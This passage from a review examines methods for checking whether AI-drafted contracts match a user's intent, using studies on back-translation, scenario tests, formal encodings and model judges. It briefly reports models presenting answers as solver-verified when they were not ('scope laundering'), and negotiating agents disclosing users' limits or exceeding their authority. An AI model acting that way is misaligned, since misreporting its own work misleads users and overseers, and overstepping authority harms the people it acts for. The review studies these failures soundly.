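Exceptions are easy to lose. Among the 26 Texas rules that no repair method could fix, Amrollahi and colleagues found several that suspend a duty under some condition. The plain-language version turned the exception into a positive statement, and the next translation reversed its meaning. In other rules, translation dropped the link between a numerical limit and the condition it depended on, or swapped "and" and "or".

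A user can catch exceptions that the restatement dropped without knowing any law. She can search the draft for "unless", "except", "only if", "provided that" and "subject to", and check that the restatement covers each one. Better still, the model that writes the restatement can list every exception separately, next to the words that create it. The search won't help if the draft never contained the exception, as with the consultant who may not send invoices to her accountant.

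A mistake that the drafting and restating models share is harder to protect against. Suppose both models treat payment for a logo as including the right to alter it, but the draft never grants that right. The restatement will still include the right, which the client wanted, so comparing the restatement with her intent won't reveal the omission.

Models do fill gaps in this way. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell which statements a clause supports, using real confidentiality agreements from ContractNLI. One clause restricts the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly imply that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, since the agreement may not state any. When the models answered directly, their most common error was to treat a statement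 as supported when the clause left it open. They did this in 12 to 30 percent of all examples.

Wang and colleagues judged inferences by strict logic, and a lawyer might accept some that they counted as errors. The strict standard is still useful for back-translation, because if a restatement depends on something the draft doesn't contain, the user should know that before she signs.

One remedy is to have the model quote the draft beside every line of its restatement, and write "the draft does not settle this" where it can't find a supporting passage. The client could then see that no clause mentions altering the logo. Having another company's model write the restatement may also help somewhat, though different models often make the same mistakes about unusual contracts. For a clause with a lot of money at stake, a lawyer's reading is a more independent check than a third model's.

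### Omissions and summaries that reassure

Back-translation restates only what the draft says, so if the draft omits a term, the restatement will too, and the user has to notice that it's missing. A program might notice the omission for her, but the evidence from medicine isn't encouraging.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes that AI writes from consultations between doctors and patients. They took accurate notes and removed a known fact, altered one or added one. Language models acting as judges then read the consultation and scored the flawed and accurate versions. A judge that guessed would score the flawed note lower half the time. The judges did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been altered or added, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when one was missing.

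Rewording the instructions helped little. The model did better when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version of this method flagged 24.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete notes. Another flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the complete ones.

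The equivalent for a contract is to split the request into separate wishes before anyone reads the restatement, then check the restatement for each one. "I own the designs, and either of us can stop with two weeks' notice" contains at least two wishes. The user may be better at this check than a model, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, and a request is much shorter than a medical consultation. But the list only includes wishes the user has expressed, so it also needs standard questions about matters such as late payment, illness and early termination.

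A summary that is easy to read can also make the user less careful, and a high readability score doesn't guarantee that the summary is complete. *Senseful Consense* (2026) describes a website's cookie notice that received a perfect score for comprehensibility. The notice told visitors that the site used cookies and that they agreed by continuing to browse, but almost nothing about what happened to their data. The summary "You own the designs once you have paid" would probably score well too, even if it left out important conditions in the draft.

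In the experiment on science news, people who read a model's explanation caught far fewer errors than people who read the source. A restatement could have the same effect if it includes a verdict such as "This contract matches your request." It would be safer to leave out the verdict, begin with what the user could lose, and present conflicts and additions as questions. The café owner would then have to answer "You could pay $8,000 and own nothing. Is that acceptable?" before she reached the terms that suit her.

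### Readers who approve without understanding

The last step assumes that the user reads the restatement and understands it. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption in a randomised experiment with 293 parents. The parents read the privacy policy of a children's learning app, answered six questions about it and decided whether to accept it. Everyone saw the full policy, but some also saw plain-language notes beside the key terms or simple slides afterwards.

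| Version of the policy | Average score, first attempt | Parents with at least five of six right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 52% | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted, with plain-language notes | 54% | 20.8% |
| The same, in sections with a minimum reading time | 52% | 14.5% |
| Full text, then timed slides in simple language | 60% | 41.7% |

The plain-language notes made almost no difference to the first scores. The slides look more promising, perhaps because the parents who saw them met the key terms twice, but their advantage over the plain text could be due to chance. Parents who saw only the plain text typically spent about ten seconds on it, so many of them can't have read it properly.

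In the groups where parents could accept the policy whatever their score, 97.3 percent of those who got fewer than five questions right accepted it anyway. Across all the groups, about 85 percent of parents said they understood the terms. A click on "approve" under a restatement would therefore reveal little about whether the user had understood it. The café owner has more at stake than someone trying out an app for a study, so she would probably read more carefully, but the experiment can't show how much more.

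In three of the groups, parents who scored too low had to reread the material and try again. They learned which of their answers were wrong, but not the right ones. Two thirds of them improved, though some of that gain may have come from already knowing the questions, and most still got fewer than five answers right. Of those who had missed the hardest question, 68.5 percent missed it again.

Teach-back is more demanding for the reader than a quiz. It comes from health care, where a nurse might explain how to take a medicine, ask the patient to describe it in their own words, and explain again if the description is wrong. Brislin recommended a related check for questionnaires, in which interviewers asked "What do you mean?" after some answers. If many people gave bizarre explanations, the question was probably flawed. A user's wrong answer could likewise mean that the restatement is unclear.

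Before the café owner signs, a drafting system could hide the restatement and ask her, "What happens to the designs if you stop after the second payment?" If she answers that she keeps the ones she has paid for, the system can show her the ownership clause and explain the conflict. Her answer also reveals what she wants, which wasn't clear from her original request. She might then ask the designer for a clause that transfers ownership of each finished piece as she pays for it.

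Ma and colleagues used a quiz, so their results are only indirect evidence about teach-back. None of these studies tested teach-back or back-translation with people about to sign a contract, so they can't show how many departures a signer would catch. Teach-back also can't correct an error in the model's restatement. If the model had told the owner that she keeps whatever she has paid for, she could repeat that accurately and still lose the designs.

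## Testing a draft with concrete cases and formal models

In a scenario test, the system generates a set of situations, asks the user what should happen in each, works out what would happen under the draft, and reports every disagreement. For example, it might ask the café owner what should happen to the designs if she stops after the second payment, then check whether the contract produces that result. Her answer is the standard the draft has to match, whereas in teach-back her answer can be wrong, because the purpose is to check whether she understood the draft.

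Suppose the three payments of $4,000 cover a logo, then menus, then a shop sign. Four cases are enough to show the problem with her ownership clause.

| Situation | What she wants | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The job finishes and she makes all three payments | She owns everything | She owns everything |
| She stops after the second payment | She owns the logo and menus | She probably owns nothing |
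| The designer stops after the second payment | She owns the logo and menus | She probably owns nothing |
| The designer delivers the sign but she never pays for it | She owns the logo and menus, but not the sign | She owns nothing |

The draft passes only the first case. A tempting repair is to give her each piece when the designer delivers it. That would fix the second and third cases, but in the fourth she would own a sign she hadn't paid for, which she doesn't expect and the designer would probably refuse. A better clause links each piece to its own payment:

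> When the Client pays an instalment, ownership of the work listed beside it in Schedule 1, including all copyright in that work, passes to the Client. The end of this Agreement does not reverse any transfer.

If Schedule 1 lists the logo, menus and sign beside the first, second and third instalments, all four cases now give the result she wants.

The designer should answer the same four questions before the two of them sign. If they disagree about a case, they can negotiate it before the work starts. If they agree by text message and the contract still misstates what they agreed, those messages could support a claim for rectification.

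### Choosing cases that separate two readings

In the café contract, "all fees" could mean the whole $12,000 or only the fees due by the time the job ends. Under either reading, she owns everything if she pays in full and nothing if she leaves the last bill unpaid. A tester who chose only those two cases would learn nothing about which reading applies. A case x separates readings A and B only if

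A(x) ≠ B(x)

and here only the two cases in which someone stops early do that.

One well-chosen example could have settled the meaning of the price clause in Chartbrook. A flat sold for £50,000 would have produced no extra payment on either side's reading, but at £200,000 only Chartbrook's reading produces one. Anyone negotiating the contract could have said which result they expected at that price, without analysing what "in excess of" attached to. If the parties had written the £200,000 example into the contract, they would probably have avoided a case that went to the House of Lords.

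A system could look for such cases by having a model write the contract ten times and comparing the drafts. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this approach on computer programs and found a serious weakness, which is that a model can misread a task the same way every time. In one task, the program had to return the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, although the task's tests required the largest whole number. Across three standard collections of tasks, models consistently chose a wrong reading in 3 to 32 percent of cases. When the descriptions were deliberately vague, the rate in one collection rose above 50 percent. Ten drafts of the café contract could similarly all make ownership depend on full payment, because that is the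 usual term.

Building the rival reading on purpose is more reliable. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) first has a model list each point that a request leaves open. For a program that calculates the volume of a sphere, one such point is how to handle a negative radius. The model then writes two throwaway programs that treat that point differently and proposes an input. The system runs both programs and keeps the input only if the results differ. It discards a radius of 3.5 but keeps −2, for which one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. A person then picks the result they want.

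On 40 programming tasks, each with one known open point, this method found a case that separated the two readings in 37 tasks with each of two models. After Mitsui removed cases that were unusable or differed for the wrong reason, 34 remained for one model and 36 for the other. Ordinary testing did much worse, since 42.7 percent of the 600 test sets that three models wrote from the same requests contained no test that separated the two readings. Nobody has reported the same experiment on contracts, where a system can't just run both versions, but the method's first step carries over easily. A drafting tool could list "what 'all fees' means if the job ends early" as an open point, write out both readings, and look for a situation where they lead to different owners.

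### Approving outcomes instead of reading code

Programmers have used this idea for some years to find out what someone wants from a program. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs and tests from one request. Each test pairs an input with a result, and the user says whether the result is right. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer.

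To save the user's time, it first asks about the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

With five candidates, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67, while a test that all five pass scores 0, because the answer couldn't narrow the choice. The method still has the weakness that Richter and Papadakis found, since it can't produce a question about a reading that none of the candidates reflects.

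Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the system on 15 programmers, who had to find the one correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. They were right 40 percent of the time when working from the code alone, and 84 percent when they first approved or rejected two tests. When they had to supply each test's result themselves, they were right 64 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40.

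The third version did worse partly because people got some results wrong. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. The researchers suspect that people might also have approved 3 if the system had suggested it. A mistake of this kind makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip a question.

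The study's participants were programmers judging short programs, so it is only indirect evidence about contracts. Still, it is consistent with the idea that a non-expert user can often judge an outcome when she can't judge a clause. Judging the ownership clause requires the café owner to know how a court would apply it, while judging the outcome "You have paid $8,000 and own nothing" only requires her to know what she wants. She could still approve a less shocking result without much thought, as many parents did with the privacy policy. It would be safer to show her both possible outcomes and ask her to choose before telling her which one the draft produces.

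More recent work evaluates the tests themselves. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a range of ways to state what a program should do, from a few approved examples to a full specification in logic. Only the user can say whether any of these is right, but software can look for specifications that are unsound (they reject correct results) or incomplete (they accept incorrect ones). Lahiri gives the example of a specification for finding the items that two lists share. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but a program could always satisfy it by returning an empty list.

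The café owner could make the same mistake. Suppose her only test is "I never own work I haven't paid for". Her original contract passes, and so would a contract under which she never owns anything. To find this gap, a system can take an outcome she approved, such as owning the logo and menus, change it to owning nothing, and check whether any of her tests fails. None does, so she needs another test.

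If she later asks the model to change the payment dates, the system can rerun all four of her approved cases to check whether ownership has changed too. In one of Mitsui's experiments, a new rule silently overrode an earlier decision. Models that compared the text of the two rules missed the conflict in all five attempts, but running the saved case revealed it. Such conflicts were too rare in the experiment to show how often rerunning cases would help. They may be more common in contracts, where clauses on payment, ownership and termination depend on one another.

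### Contracts as logic and code

A system has to work out what the draft requires before it can compare that with the user's answer. It can ask a model to read the contract and answer directly, or it can have someone encode the contract first, which means rewriting it as logic or code that a computer can run. In a simplified form, the likely reading of the original ownership clause and the repaired clause become:

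Original: she owns any piece if total paid = $12,000

Repaired: she owns a piece if she has paid the instalment for that piece

The program will then always give the same answer to the same facts, which a model may not. It can also check every combination of the facts it contains, including ones a person might not think of. For example, suppose the owner had repaired her clause by changing "all fees under this Agreement" to "all fees due at that time". This lets her keep the logo and menus if she stops after two payments. But if she stops in the first week, before any payment is due, there are no fees to pay, so on a literal reading she owns the designer's first sketches for free.

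Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used this kind of search to compare different encodings of the same law. They had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law, matched the parts that dealt with the same concept, and used a solver to list the situations in which two encodings disagreed. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed somewhere. Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the nine models, turned a selection of the differences into 148 short stories for a lawyer to judge.

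During a sign-up meeting in one story, a gym manager makes up a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. EU law protects consumers from unfair terms that they didn't individually negotiate, and the gym can't prove that this one was negotiated. Claude Opus 4.6's encoding classified the term as unfair. Kimi K2.5's did not, because it wrongly required the gym to have also written the term in advance, an error that the story made easy to see. In another story, the encodings split four to four over whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police. The European Commission and campaigners also disagree about how to read the law on this point.

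Comparing encodings can't reveal a mistake they all share. In the gym example, Kimi's and GLM-5.1's encodings shared a second error, about what counts as individual negotiation, so the comparison could not reveal it. Vernie and Grabmair also did not check whether each story accurately described the disagreement it was based on.

### Nine claims on a hospital policy

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) compares direct answers with encodings on a simplified version of a Chubb hospital insurance policy. The policy pays when sickness or accidental injury puts the customer in hospital. It excludes anyone aged 80 or over, and injuries from skydiving or from service as a soldier, firefighter or police officer. The customer must also have a medical check-up within six months and send in proof within seven.

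Each model decided whether nine claims were covered. In the first method, it read the policy and answered yes or no. In the second, it translated the policy and the claims into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, and the researchers worked out what the programs implied. They ran each of these two methods ten times. In the third, an expert told the model which facts every claim would contain, such as the reason for going to hospital, and the model wrote only the rules. The researchers tested four models with the third method, using five encodings from each.

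| Model | Direct answers | Model's own encoding | Encoding with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (preview version in the first two columns) | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 73% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 56% | Not tested |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 50% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% | 41% | Not tested |

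OpenAI's o3-mini, which appeared only in the guided test, also scored 100 percent.

The five models that scored 78 percent got the same two claims wrong every time. In one, a police officer went to hospital because his son had bitten him on the ankle. The policy covers this, since the injury didn't arise from police work, but the models seem to have rejected the claim because he was a police officer. In the other, a man punched himself in the face to impress his friends. The researchers decided that this was not an accidental injury. A lawyer could argue that he meant to throw the punch but not to end up in hospital, so that claim is a less certain test of accuracy.

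Encoding without guidance made most models perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so a customer lost cover only if they were, for example, both a firefighter and over 80. Many programs were too ambiguous to run, so the researchers had to work through them by hand.

The perfect scores with guidance are less impressive than they look because the researchers had already translated the nine claims into Prolog, so the model no longer had to decide how a bitten ankle related to police service. Longer rules were also harder. On two fertility coverages from a real student health plan, o1 scored 95 and 87 percent with guidance, while GPT-4o scored 56 and 37 percent. In one encoding, GPT-4o captured a rule that changed at age 40 but left out another that began at 39.

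Today's models would very likely write better Prolog than these old ones. But the comparison suggests that much of the benefit came from an expert deciding which facts mattered, and the café owner has no such expert. For a short contract like hers, asking a model directly about each case, several times and in neutral wording, is probably as good as having it write a program.

### Formal answers that no solver produced

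A model can also present an answer as the product of formal logic when it isn't. In the study of confidentiality agreements described earlier, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of 610 examples, a model judged whether a clause supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open, which are the three answers ContractNLI uses. The model answered directly in one version of the test, and in another it translated the clause and statement into logic and then reported what a solver would conclude. The researchers also ran a real solver on the same logic.

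| Model | Direct answer | Model's report of the solver's result | Real solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Writing out the logic raised Claude's accuracy by 20 points and helped two other models slightly, while GPT-OSS and DeepSeek did a little worse. But the models often said that the clause supported or contradicted the statement when the real solver, given their own logic, left the question open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It happened in 15.3 percent of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5 percent for Qwen, though Qwen's figure falls to 28.6 percent without the cases in which its code never worked.

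The reported answers were also right more often than the solver's, so Claude's would be a good choice for someone who only wanted the best guess. The solver scored low partly because the translations it was given were faulty. Even after three rounds of repair, 28.7 percent of Llama's programs were unusable, though none of Claude's were. Some translations also contained rules that were not in the contract. One model, translating a clause that required a party to return materials on request, added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the agreement ends.

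A label such as "formally verified" can mislead a user if the model reached the answer by ordinary reading. A drafting tool should run the solver itself and show its result separately from the model's opinion. A finding that a clause leaves a question open can also be useful. *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026) proposes finding the smallest missing assumption that would settle the question and asking a lawyer whether the law supplies it. For the café contract, the assumption might be that "all fees" includes fees for work the designer never did. The owner doesn't need to know whether a court would accept that, because she can write the answer she wants into the clause.

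### Cases and standards that tests miss

The repaired ownership clause passes all four of the café owner's cases, but none of them involves a rejected sketch. If the designer draws three logos and the owner picks one, Schedule 1 doesn't settle whether she owns the other two. A search through every combination wouldn't find this gap either, because it can only combine facts that someone has put into the model. Checking the draft against a standard list of events, such as late payment, illness, rejected work and the sale of the business, would catch more of these gaps, but not all of them. For instance, if the designer had made the logo entirely with an image generator, American law might recognise no copyright to transfer.

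Terms such as "reasonable" and "fair" have no fixed outcome to compute. Lawmakers use them to leave decisions to judges, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that they can't be broken down into well-defined factors. An encoding can leave the judgment to a person and compute the rest. For "reasonable revisions", a person could decide whether a sixth round of changes was reasonable, and the program could then work out who pays for it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the work in a related way to review confidentiality agreements, with a model answering small questions about the text and fixed logic combining the answers.

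Scenario tests can still help with a vague term. The owner and designer might agree that two rounds of changes are free and twenty are not, but leave the numbers in between unsettled. If they give different answers about five rounds, they can set a limit or knowingly accept the risk of a dispute.

Mistakes can also carry over from the draft into the encoding, or enter during the translation. If the draft omits an exception, an accurate encoding will omit it too, as a plain-language restatement would, and only the user's answer to a relevant case can reveal the omission. If the model encodes "all fees" incorrectly, the program will pass the original clause, and the computed result will falsely reassure the café owner. A round-trip check can catch some translation errors, but not those that every step preserves.

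Encoding errors are hard to spot, even for the person running the test. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a trial in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT translated four legal statements into code. Its author was the only judge of the results and did not notice three of the failures until preparing the paper. Code can also run and still be wrong. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8 percent of the code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law was syntactically valid, meaning only that it followed the programming language's grammar. *ATA* (2025), which automatically translates insurance terms into logic, warns that the result may contain errors unless an expert checks it. Encoding is difficult partly because contracts redefine ordinary words, as when a policy excludes cousins from "relative".

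Researchers seldom have independent evidence that an encoding is right. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), they usually compare encodings of law with official software, a calculator or other encodings, rather than with records of what happened in real cases. A new private contract has no such records, so any result that matters should be checked against the words of the clause, which are what a court will read.

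Users may also change their answers when they learn what an outcome costs. The café owner said she should keep the logo and menus if she stopped after two payments, but nobody had mentioned a price. Suppose the designer wants an extra $500 to accept the repaired clause. If the owner's only concern is losing $8,000 worth of work, the clause is worth buying when she thinks the chance of that is above about 6 percent (500 ÷ 8,000). She may decide the chance is lower and keep the original wording. The system should therefore ask her again once the designer has named a price, and record her second answer. If she keeps the original clause, she would still have nothing if she stopped early, but the clause would no longer depart from her intent, because she chose it knowing what it does.

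## How intent fidelity could be measured

The café owner's four cases were enough to choose between two ownership clauses, but not to judge how faithful her whole contract is or whether scenario tests catch more departures from intent than back-translation does. To answer those questions, researchers need a measure that works on other documents and gives roughly the same result when different people apply it.

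Measuring intent fidelity starts with a record of what the user wants, made before she sees the draft. After reading that the designs become hers on full payment, she may decide that this is what she meant all along. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a collection of command-line tasks that software generated from recordings of people at work, offers a precedent. Three of its authors checked 150 of the tasks. Each read the recording and wrote one sentence about what the person was trying to do before judging whether the generated task kept to that purpose. By majority vote, 136 did. The checkers had to guess the intent from a recording, but a drafting study could ask the user.

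The measure also needs a reliable interpretation of the draft. For now, lawyers have to provide it by judging what a court would probably do, without knowing which answer the user hopes for. Finally, the measure needs a rule for combining the results, because a contract can match the user's wishes in nine situations and cause her to lose her business in the tenth.

### Scores that miss the user's intent

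Comparing a draft's wording with a reference text is a quick way to score it but works badly for legal documents. "All fees under this Agreement" and "all fees then due under this Agreement" differ by two words, but only the second clearly lets a café owner who stops after two payments keep the designs.

*CaseGen* (2025), a test of writing legal case documents such as defence statements and judgments, compared automatic scores with legal experts' ratings. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words appear in the same order in both texts, had a correlation of only 0.264 with the experts' ratings. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, had a correlation of 0.239. Beauchemin and colleagues point out that many such scores fail even simple checks, such as whether two identical sentences get full marks and two unrelated ones get none. In DELEGATE-52, generic similarity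 scores were also weak indicators of damage.

Asking users whether they are satisfied has a different flaw, which is that they may not have noticed a problem. The café owner would have given her contract full marks on the day she signed it, because she discovered the problem only when she stopped the job. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) cites trials at Anthropic in which AI agents traded on employees' behalf. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees didn't notice the difference.

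General quality scores don't account for whose wishes a document should follow. In *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Peng (2026) measured how much these scores can miss. Peng wrote 30 detailed requests for travel plans, business analyses and technical documents, removed one detail at a time, such as the audience or the budget, and had models answer the shortened requests. A language model acting as a judge then rated each answer from 1 to 5 as a whole and scored it on each detail of the complete request. Peng combined the detail scores in a weighted sum.

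The judge gave 25.7 percent of the Chinese answers and 58.6 percent of the English ones a perfect overall score but less than 0.8 out of 1 on the details. Two people who rated 25 of these answers gave them an average of 3.1 instead of the judge's 5. They were harsher than the judge in general, giving 3.9 to answers that did well on both scores, so missed details explain only part of the gap. But across 60 answers, their detail scores correlated with the judge's at 0.695, compared with 0.251 for the overall scores. Detail-by-detail scoring is therefore a better starting point, although the sample is small and contained no legal documents.

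### An illustrative formula

A similar weighted sum can score a contract by situation. Let s be a situation and w(s) its weight, which here is how likely it is. Then:

F = (sum of w(s) where the wanted and actual outcomes agree) ÷ (sum of all w(s))

F is 1 if the draft does what the user wants in every situation and 0 if it never does. The formula is an illustration, not an established measure, and the weights in this example are invented.

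| Situation | Weight | Does the draft do what she wants? |
|---|---|---|
| The job finishes on time and she pays in full | 0.70 | Yes |
| She stops after two payments | 0.15 | No |
| The designer stops after two payments | 0.05 | No |
| The designer delivers late | 0.08 | Yes |
| The job finishes and she reuses the designs in a second café | 0.02 | Yes |

The weights add up to 1, so F = 0.70 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.80. If each early stop costs her the $8,000 she has paid, her expected loss is (0.15 + 0.05) × $8,000 = $1,600, and her worst loss is $8,000.

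The score depends heavily on the weights. If the chance that she stops early is 0.30 and the chance of a smooth finish is only 0.55, F falls to 0.65 and the expected loss rises to $2,800. Comparisons between drafts can be more stable. The repaired clause, which ties each piece of work to its own payment, gives her what she wants in all five situations, so it scores higher than the original whatever the weights are. Even a perfect score covers only the situations on the list, and this list leaves out the rejected sketches.

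### What the average hides

Suppose another draft fails only when she reuses the designs in a second café, but the designer could then claim $100,000. This draft scores 0.98, but its expected loss is 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000, more than the original's, and a $100,000 loss could close the business. Expected loss reflects part of the danger that F misses, but it still equates a 2 percent chance of losing $100,000 with a certain loss of $2,000, which the café could probably survive.

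Narayanan and Singh avoid averaging by scoring each clause by its worst defect. They write the rule as:

R_final(x) = max s_d(x), for every d in D

Here x is a clause, D is the set of qualities and critical failures being checked, and s_d(x) is the severity, from 1 to 5, of the clause's defect on item d. If a clause scores 1 on eight qualities and 5 on legal soundness, its average is about 1.4, which makes the clause look nearly ready to use, but its score under the worst-defect rule is 5.

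In their results, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's clauses averaged no worse than 2.60 on any one quality, between "generally safe" and "ambiguous or risky". But more than a quarter of the clauses had a defect at level 4 or 5.

But the rule gives a clause with one serious defect the same score as a clause with five, and one mistaken rating can make it reject a sound clause. If a judge had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a serious defect on each of nine qualities, the rule would reject 37 percent of sound clauses (1 − 0.95⁹). It is therefore safer to report the worst loss alongside F and the expected loss, and to name the situation that causes the worst loss. The warning "You could pay $8,000 and own nothing" is more useful to the café owner than a score of 0.80.

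### Scoring against a term sheet

Some tests start from written instructions, unlike the hidden-term tests discussed earlier, which measure how well a model guesses what two parties agreed. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) uses a drafting test called OI-Contract, based on the Japanese government's model contracts. An AI model writes a whole contract from a term sheet, which is a short list of a deal's main points. Claude Opus 5.5 then checks, row by row, whether the draft carries out each point and is consistent with the term sheet and the official contract.

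On six contracts that Shin kept out of training, XLaw-JP-27B, a small model specialised in Japanese law, scored 0.829 out of 1. Opus scored 0.978, but it graded its own work, which Shin warns may have inflated its score. Six contracts are also too few to distinguish between models with similar scores.

Row-by-row scoring would catch a missing notice period or a wrong price. It would probably still pass the café owner's contract, because no row would cover what happens to the designs when one party ends the arrangement.

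Shin's companion test suggests that models are worse at identifying such consequences. A model reviewed a single clause for a client, and Opus checked how many of the points in the official commentary the review raised. XLaw-JP-27B raised 24 percent and Opus 47.5 percent. In one trademark licence, the main risk was that misuse by the licensee would let anyone ask for the trademark's cancellation. XLaw-JP-27B wrote a fluent review about royalties and quality control but missed this risk. The two tests use different scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a high drafting score doesn't guarantee that a model will identify the terms' consequences.

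### Scoring 9,000 smart contracts

Goel, Capponi and colleagues (2026), in *SmartEval*, scored smart contracts, the money-handling programs introduced earlier. GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,000 of them from written specifications. A model judge scored each program from 0 to 100 on five qualities, and the researchers combined the scores:

Score = 0.25M₁ + 0.15M₂ + 0.15M₃ + 0.35M₄ + 0.10M₅

M₁ covers whether the requested functions are present and complete, M₂ the variables, M₃ the stages a contract passes through, M₄ the business logic and M₅ the quality of the code. The average score was 81.54. Business logic, which includes obligations, payments and deadlines, had the lowest average at 76.73. Among the 2,398 weaker programs, the most common fault was missing logic, at 35.3 percent. The average score fell from 87.2 for simple specifications to 71.8 for complex ones.

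This average also hides serious failures. At least 1,187 programs didn't compile, so they couldn't run. Only about 290 programs scored below 70, so roughly 900 of those that couldn't run must have scored 70 or more.

Experts' programs for the same specifications averaged 73.25, about eight points below the model's. Goel and colleagues explain that models follow a specification literally, while experts merge functions and simplify the design to save running costs. The score therefore rewards closeness to the written request, but a client might prefer the expert's version.

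To check the judge, three doctoral students scored 30 of the programs. Their average was 81.88, almost the same as the judge's average for all 9,000. This comparison can't show that the judge agreed with the students about any particular program, because a judge that rated the worst programs highest could produce the same average.

SmartEval also didn't test how the programs behaved when run. In the transaction tests described earlier, rewriting programs for security made them behave less like the originals. In SmartEval, adding a similar security step raised the average quality score slightly, from 82.64 to 83.44. The samples differ, but these results suggest that a quality score can rise while fidelity falls.

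### Checking an agent's duties to its user

Faithful Delegates? tests AI agents that negotiate for a user, for example over a refund or a used car. In one scenario, Ethan wants to reduce a $5,450 hospital bill. His agent may agree to pay up to $2,650, must ask him about anything between that and $3,600, and must never agree to more. Ethan also tells it not to mention his inheritance.

Software checks the record of each negotiation against five duties that American law places on human agents: loyalty, staying within the authority given, confidentiality, honesty and diligence. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without breaching any of the first three. In some scenarios, the right outcome is no deal.

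Liu tested 17 models on 1,435 scenarios each. Their success rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent, while a simple scripted agent reached 92 percent. The models made 13,755 agreements, and 48 percent of these involved a breach of at least one of the three duties. A test that counted only completed deals would have treated all 13,755 as successes.

The 48 percent includes many breaches that concerned what the agent revealed, so it is not the share of deals with unacceptable terms. All but one of the models disclosed the user's limit more often than they broke it. Disclosure hurt the user in this test because the other side then offered exactly that limit. When one sentence disclosing the limit was added to the scripted agent's messages, its average gain fell from 70 percent of the best achievable result to zero. Real opponents may take less advantage of a disclosure. The models tested were also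 ones that anyone can download, and the largest closed models might do better.

The user's wishes are mostly numbers and simple prohibitions, such as a $3,600 limit, so a program can compute the test's main score without a model judge. But a program can't determine whether "all fees" includes fees for work the designer never did.

### How well model judges agree with experts

Some results for model judges are encouraging. The scores from CaseGen's judge had a correlation of 0.726 with legal experts' scores, far higher than the similarity scores had. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, three experts graded the same answers and differed by about two points out of ten on average. A group of model judges came closer to the average grade of any two experts than the third expert did.

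AI judges can do worse on model-written text, which is what a drafting study would have them grade. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, compared GPT-5.4-mini's grades with an expert's. The model passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by models, though the sample of reviewers was small. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded model-written answers to an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. It scored every answer higher than the official committee did and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had listed.

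Patent applications are closer to contracts, because their claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) compared a patent attorney's scores for 22 drafts, on a scale from 1 to 10, with a model judge's average scores over five attempts.

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average score minus the attorney's |
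|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.825 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure of the invention | 0.624 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.207 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.103 | +0.06 |
| Ability to withstand the patent office's review | 0.042 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.717 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation looks respectable mainly because of the figures and the disclosure. On the claims, which matter most legally, the judge's ranking was almost unrelated to the attorney's. That may be partly because both gave nearly every draft a similar score for its claims, leaving little to rank. The study also used only one attorney, so it can't show how closely two attorneys would have agreed.

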